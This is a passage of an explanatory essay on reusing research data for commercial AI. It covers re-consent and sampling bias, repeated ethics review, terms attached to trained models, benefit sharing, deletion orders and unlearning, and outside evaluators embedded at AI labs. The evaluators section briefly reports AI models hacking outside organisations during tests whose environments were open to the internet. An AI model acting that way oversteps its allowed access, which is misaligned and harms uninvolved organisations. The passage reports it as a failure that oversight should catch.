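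The usual objection to asking contributors for consent again is that it shrinks and distorts the data. Suppose a university wants to license data on 10,000 contributors to a company. If it can reach 6,000 of them and 80% of those agree, data on 4,800 people remains.

If the losses were random, they would be tolerable for many purposes. The margin of error on an average would grow by about 44%, because it depends on the square root of the sample size. The loss is more serious for rare conditions. If a disease affects 1 person in 500, about 10 of an original 20 cases would remain, which may be too few to study.

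But the losses are unlikely to be random. Suppose that 2,000 of the contributors move house often, and that they are both harder to find and less willing to agree:

| Group | Contributors | Reached | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 8,000 | 5,200 (65%) | 4,264 (82% of those reached) |
| Frequent movers | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 536 (67% of those reached) |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | 4,800 (80% of those reached) |

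Frequent movers fall from 20% of the data to about 11%. A model trained on the remaining data would learn less about them, and recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't fix that. Analysts could restore the original proportions by counting each remaining mover about 1.8 times and each settled person about 0.9 times. This works only if the remaining movers resemble those who were lost. If people often moved because they were ill, the sickest would be missing, and weighting couldn't correct for their absence.

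The 80% in the example is plausible. *Glad You Asked* (Ludman et al., 2010) reports that researchers asked 1,340 people in an existing US study for permission to put their data in a federal genetic database, and 1,159 (86%) agreed. Those people already knew the researchers, and the request came from scientists rather than a company. Trust falls sharply when companies are involved, so agreement to a commercial licence could be much lower.

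### Whether silence can count as agreement

The university in the example could keep far more data by removing only the data of people who say no. It would lose the data of 1,200 contributors and keep that of 8,800, including the 4,000 it never reached.

If the 4,000 people who did not answer felt the same way as those who did, 800 of them would have refused. Counting silence as agreement would put those 800 people's data in a product they object to. Counting it as refusal would exclude the other 3,200, who would have agreed, but they would lose very little by being left out.

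The reason for a person's silence also matters. Someone who received two clear messages and ignored an easy opt-out at least had a choice. The letters to all 4,000 people in the example went to old addresses, so they had no such choice, and their silence is not evidence of what they want.

Under the GDPR, silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent, so an organisation that relied on an opt-out would need another legal basis. In a follow-up survey of people who had agreed to the genetic database, Ludman and colleagues found that 69% considered it very important that they had been asked, and 40% would have found an opt-out unacceptable.

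A reasonable compromise would depend on whether the new use could be reversed. For its own research, the university could keep using data from the 4,000 people it has not reached, if it posts a public notice and removes anyone who later objects. But it should leave them out of any dataset it gives a company to train a model, because by the time someone objects a year later, the model may already have been trained on their data.

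### A second ethics review

When a holder can't reach people, a committee could at least review the new use on their behalf. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), based partly on workshops with 42 people from public and private AI research institutions, found that committees traditionally evaluate a project only once, before it begins. It recommends several reviews for high-risk work, for example when researchers collect data and again when they publish. Annual reviews could miss a change to commercial use entirely, since image generators, according to the institute, went from early research to commercial products in less than a year.

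*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a March 2024 workshop at Oxford University that recommended a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change significantly. The university has since begun setting up a register of AI studies and monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. Some workshop participants feared that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk, even one that only used a model to turn findings into art. The proposal mainly concerned changes in method. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that to follow research through to a product, university committees would have to work with funders, data access committees and the bodies that approve new technologies.

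The most detailed proposal came in 2026. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, in *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, want reviewers to check for "ethical continuity", meaning that a new use is still justifiable given what people expected and permitted when they handed over their data. They divide this into four parts:

- **Provenance:** can the holder trace where the data came from and who has changed them?
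- **Semantics:** do the labels still mean the same thing in the new setting?
- **Authorisation:** does the use still fit the original permission or, where nobody asked for consent, the public reason for collecting the data?
- **Relational standing:** can the people affected object, influence the terms or share in the benefits?

An easy mistake is to find good evidence on one of these and stop asking about the others. For example, when critics raised a question about authorisation, UK Biobank answered largely by stressing that the data carried no names.

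Adebamowo and colleagues want committees to review the reuse of data again only after certain changes, because reviewing every reuse would slow useful research and burden poorer institutions most. Repeating a study with the same variables would not trigger a review. Commercialisation would, as would a transfer from a public to a private body, a transfer across borders, or a change that is hard to reverse. Applicants would then write a statement of a page or two, naming the weakest of the four parts and proposing a safeguard for it. Reviewers could disagree with their assessment, and should look harder if applicants claimed that no part was weak.

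One worked example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records from five hospitals. The records never leave the hospitals, so provenance is strong. However, the hospitals define sepsis differently, and the smaller ones have little say over the model or any revenue. More paperwork about data security would not help with either problem. The reviewers let development continue in stages, require each hospital to check its labels, give all five a role in running the network, and forbid outside commercialisation until the authorisation has been reviewed again.

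This is a sensible way to focus a committee's limited time, and it would have changed the Paige deal. The hospital's ethics approval there did not settle the pathologists' complaints about what patients knew and about insiders' shares. But this is still a proposal, and UK Biobank's approval of Heliospect suggests that a further review helps only if the reviewers ask what the applicant intends to sell and have the authority to refuse. Most university boards don't have that authority over a company, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that companies' own ethics committees often keep their procedures and decisions secret.

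### Conditions that travel with data and models

A data holder can also attach terms that bind whoever receives the data next. It is harder to make those terms apply to a model trained on the data.

Researchers must apply to use the controlled-access genetic data held by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and they may not pass on the data or "data derivatives". On March 28, 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* declared that generative models trained on these data, including the models' parameters, are derivatives too. Researchers may still build such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They may not keep the model when the project closes, though they may apply for a renewal.

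Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the rule as a temporary pause and asked for advice on preventing models from memorising and leaking data. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested this risk by planting artificial "canary" sequences in the training data, repeating some more than others, and then trying to extract them or tell whether a model had seen them. Every type of model tested had memorised some of its training data to a measurable extent. A sequence repeated many times is easier to memorise than a record that appears once, so this is better evidence that leaks can happen than of how common they would be.

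If Memorial Sloan Kettering had attached terms like NIH's to its slides, Tempus would have needed its own approval to acquire Paige's models with the rest of the company, and the hospital would have had a chance to reconsider. But NIH's rule wouldn't have prevented the embryo-screening dispute even if UK Biobank had adopted it, because the rule covers generative models and a polygenic score is a list of weights.

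The rule is also based on privacy, not on what participants agreed to. If engineers could guarantee that a model leaked no data, NIH's stated reason for restricting it would no longer apply, but a participant could still object to how a company used the model. *Regulating genome language models* identifies the related problem that such models can generate insights beyond the scope of the original consent.

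Combining datasets creates another difficulty. Hanley and colleagues imagine a brain model trained on epilepsy recordings that patients gave for medical research, meditation app data with broad reuse rights, and data from a study of cognitive decline. They ask whether the developer should have to release the model under the strictest of the three sets of terms. That would respect everyone's consent, but it would give developers a reason to leave out the epilepsy patients and train on the app's customers, who had the weakest protection. A better rule might be to restrict each use of the model according to the terms relevant to that use, such as a ban on workplace monitoring, though somebody would have to enforce it.

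The main weakness of any condition that travels with the data is enforcement. The face datasets kept circulating after their creators withdrew them, and investigators linked the UK Biobank listings to projects by Chinese hospital researchers who had signed contracts. Inoue and Viberg Johansson, responding to those listings in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, call for oversight that continues after access, with usage logs, outside audits and closer checks on riskier uses such as model training. They also warn that slow and complicated controls can make data less safe, because researchers get round them by saving files locally or sending them informally. Researchers make the same complaint about NIH's systems. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026), commenting on a wider draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December, asked the agency not to impose rigid security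 standards on poorly funded institutions and to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments.

### Sharing the benefits

The Canavan families, who wanted an affordable test, would probably have gained more from a contract about benefits than from a better consent form. PXE International, a patients' group that Patrick and Sharon Terry founded after their children were diagnosed with a rare inherited disorder, did secure such terms. It collected samples itself and made researchers agree to share any rights in what they found. It obtained a stake in the patent on the gene, which gave it a say in how companies could use the discovery.

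Few contributors have that much bargaining power, and paying each of them would rarely be worthwhile. If Memorial Sloan Kettering's stake in Paige was still worth $7.3 million at the sale, that was about 29 cents for each of its 25 million slides. Industry's £250 million for UK Biobank is £500 per volunteer, which is more noticeable. But the volunteers had accepted that they would not benefit financially, and the money has supported the research they joined to help.

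Sharing benefits with a group therefore makes more sense. In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international body of geneticists, suggested that companies give 1% to 3% of their annual net profit to healthcare or humanitarian work. A hospital could instead ask for free use of the finished product, as the University of Chicago did for its own research. It could also ask for lower prices in the communities that supplied the data. Adebamowo and colleagues consider such terms especially important when data move from poor communities to institutions with far more money and technical skill.

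However, someone has to decide who belongs to the group, and a percentage of profit is worth nothing while an AI company is losing money. Payment can also replace permission. The Havasupai would not have accepted research on schizophrenia and migration just because the university offered them a royalty. A hospital that receives shares also has one more reason to approve the next deal.

### Deleting the model

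A regulator can order a company to delete what it built with unlawfully obtained data. The best-known example did not involve research, but it shows how such an order could work. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever, which began using face recognition to sort people's pictures in February 2017. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the company had misled users by saying the feature would stay off unless they turned it on. It said Everalbum had switched the feature on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts.

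Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had built with users' pictures. The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) notes, so Everalbum couldn't keep a model just because most of its training data came from elsewhere. Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the company had to give up the "fruits of its deception", according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*.

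An order to delete trained models would address a weakness in the withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M, which let companies keep whatever they had already trained. But such an order requires a legal violation, and a company that downloaded a public dataset of faces had made no promise to the people in it. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, traces the remedy to a 2019 FTC order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and counts at least nine settlements since. She argues that it is often a poor fit for the harm, because many companies may depend on one model. The remedy also doesn't always fall on whoever broke the promise. If a hospital broke its word and sold records to an AI company, deleting the model would hurt the buyer and the doctors using it, while the hospital could keep the money.

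In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate on March 30, 2026, and did not accuse Clarifai. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the order forbids OkCupid and its affiliate to misrepresent how they handle personal data. It does not require them to pay or delete anything. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* contrasts this with the commission's practice under its previous chair, when deletion was common. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, 12 years after receiving the photos.

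"Unlearning" is meant to remove the influence of particular records without destroying the whole model. The reliable method is to retrain the model without those records, which is expensive for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a less expensive method, in which the developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. However, the developer has to plan for this before training, and splitting the data can make the system less accurate.

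Other methods adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted material, but the material may still be in the model. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods on language models and found that the models retained about 21% of the material that was supposed to be removed. When the researchers stored the models' weights less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Newer techniques may do better, but a contributor has no practical way to check. Adebamowo and colleagues add that deleting someone's record gives that person no say over how the model behaves.

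### Evaluators inside AI companies

These measures would have done little for the organisations that AI models hacked during tests, because those organisations had contributed nothing and had no agreement to enforce. Someone at the developer would have had to notice that the test environment was open to the internet. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give outsiders access.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce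 and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

An evaluator with this access could have asked Anthropic how it knew that its tests were sealed, months before the company searched its own records. That is an improvement on relying on a developer to find and report its own mistakes. But Anthropic and OpenAI grant access by agreement, so an evaluator who wants to keep it has some reason to be tactful. Bank examiners get their powers from law, so a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they look at.

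The arrangements also focus on whether models are dangerous. Neither announcement assigns anyone to check what red-teamers, chatbot users or patients agreed to when they supplied data. The companies could add this check fairly easily, since an evaluator who can already read internal documents could compare a dataset's original terms with the products that now depend on it.

### Whether research is already policed too strictly

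All these proposals add duties for organisations that began with research. Critics reply that society already wrongly scrutinises people who test an idea while ignoring those who impose it on everyone untested. Facebook caused an outcry when it hid some of its users' negative posts for a week and measured the effect, but few people would have noticed if it had hidden them permanently as a design decision.

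Michelle Meyer and colleagues looked for this double standard in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people on nine topics, including healthcare, driverless cars and poverty. In a typical study, each person read one version of a scenario and rated the decision on a five-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety steps when inserting a tube into a vein. Depending on the version, the director printed the steps on every doctor's badge, put them on a poster in every room, or randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives.

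People often rated the experiment as inappropriate even when other participants had found both the badge and the poster acceptable. The effect was just as strong among people with more education or scientific knowledge, and among relevant professionals. Some seemed to think the director needed consent to try a policy on half the patients but not to impose it on all of them. Others assumed experts should already know what works. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

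Researchers dispute how general this is. In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worse of the two policies it tested. On that view, people who object to an experiment mostly object to one of its policies. Either way, Meyer and her colleagues provide good grounds for light review when an organisation compares two ordinary, acceptable options.

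Their results are less relevant to most disputes over commercial use. The Havasupai, for instance, were not objecting to random assignment. Even if experiments became easier to run, an organisation would still have to honour what it told people when it collected their data.

The critics have a strong point about incentives. If only former research projects had to ask contributors for consent again and face a second review, a company could avoid both by never calling its work research. It could collect the same data under broad terms of service and start selling at once. So the duties should depend on what an organisation does with people's data and how much harm could follow. California's permits work this way, applying to any company that wants to put a driverless car on the road. Many more companies would have to comply, so regulators would need to keep the requirements light for low-risk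 products. But a university spin-off and a company that had never mentioned research would have the same duties before training a product on patients' scans.
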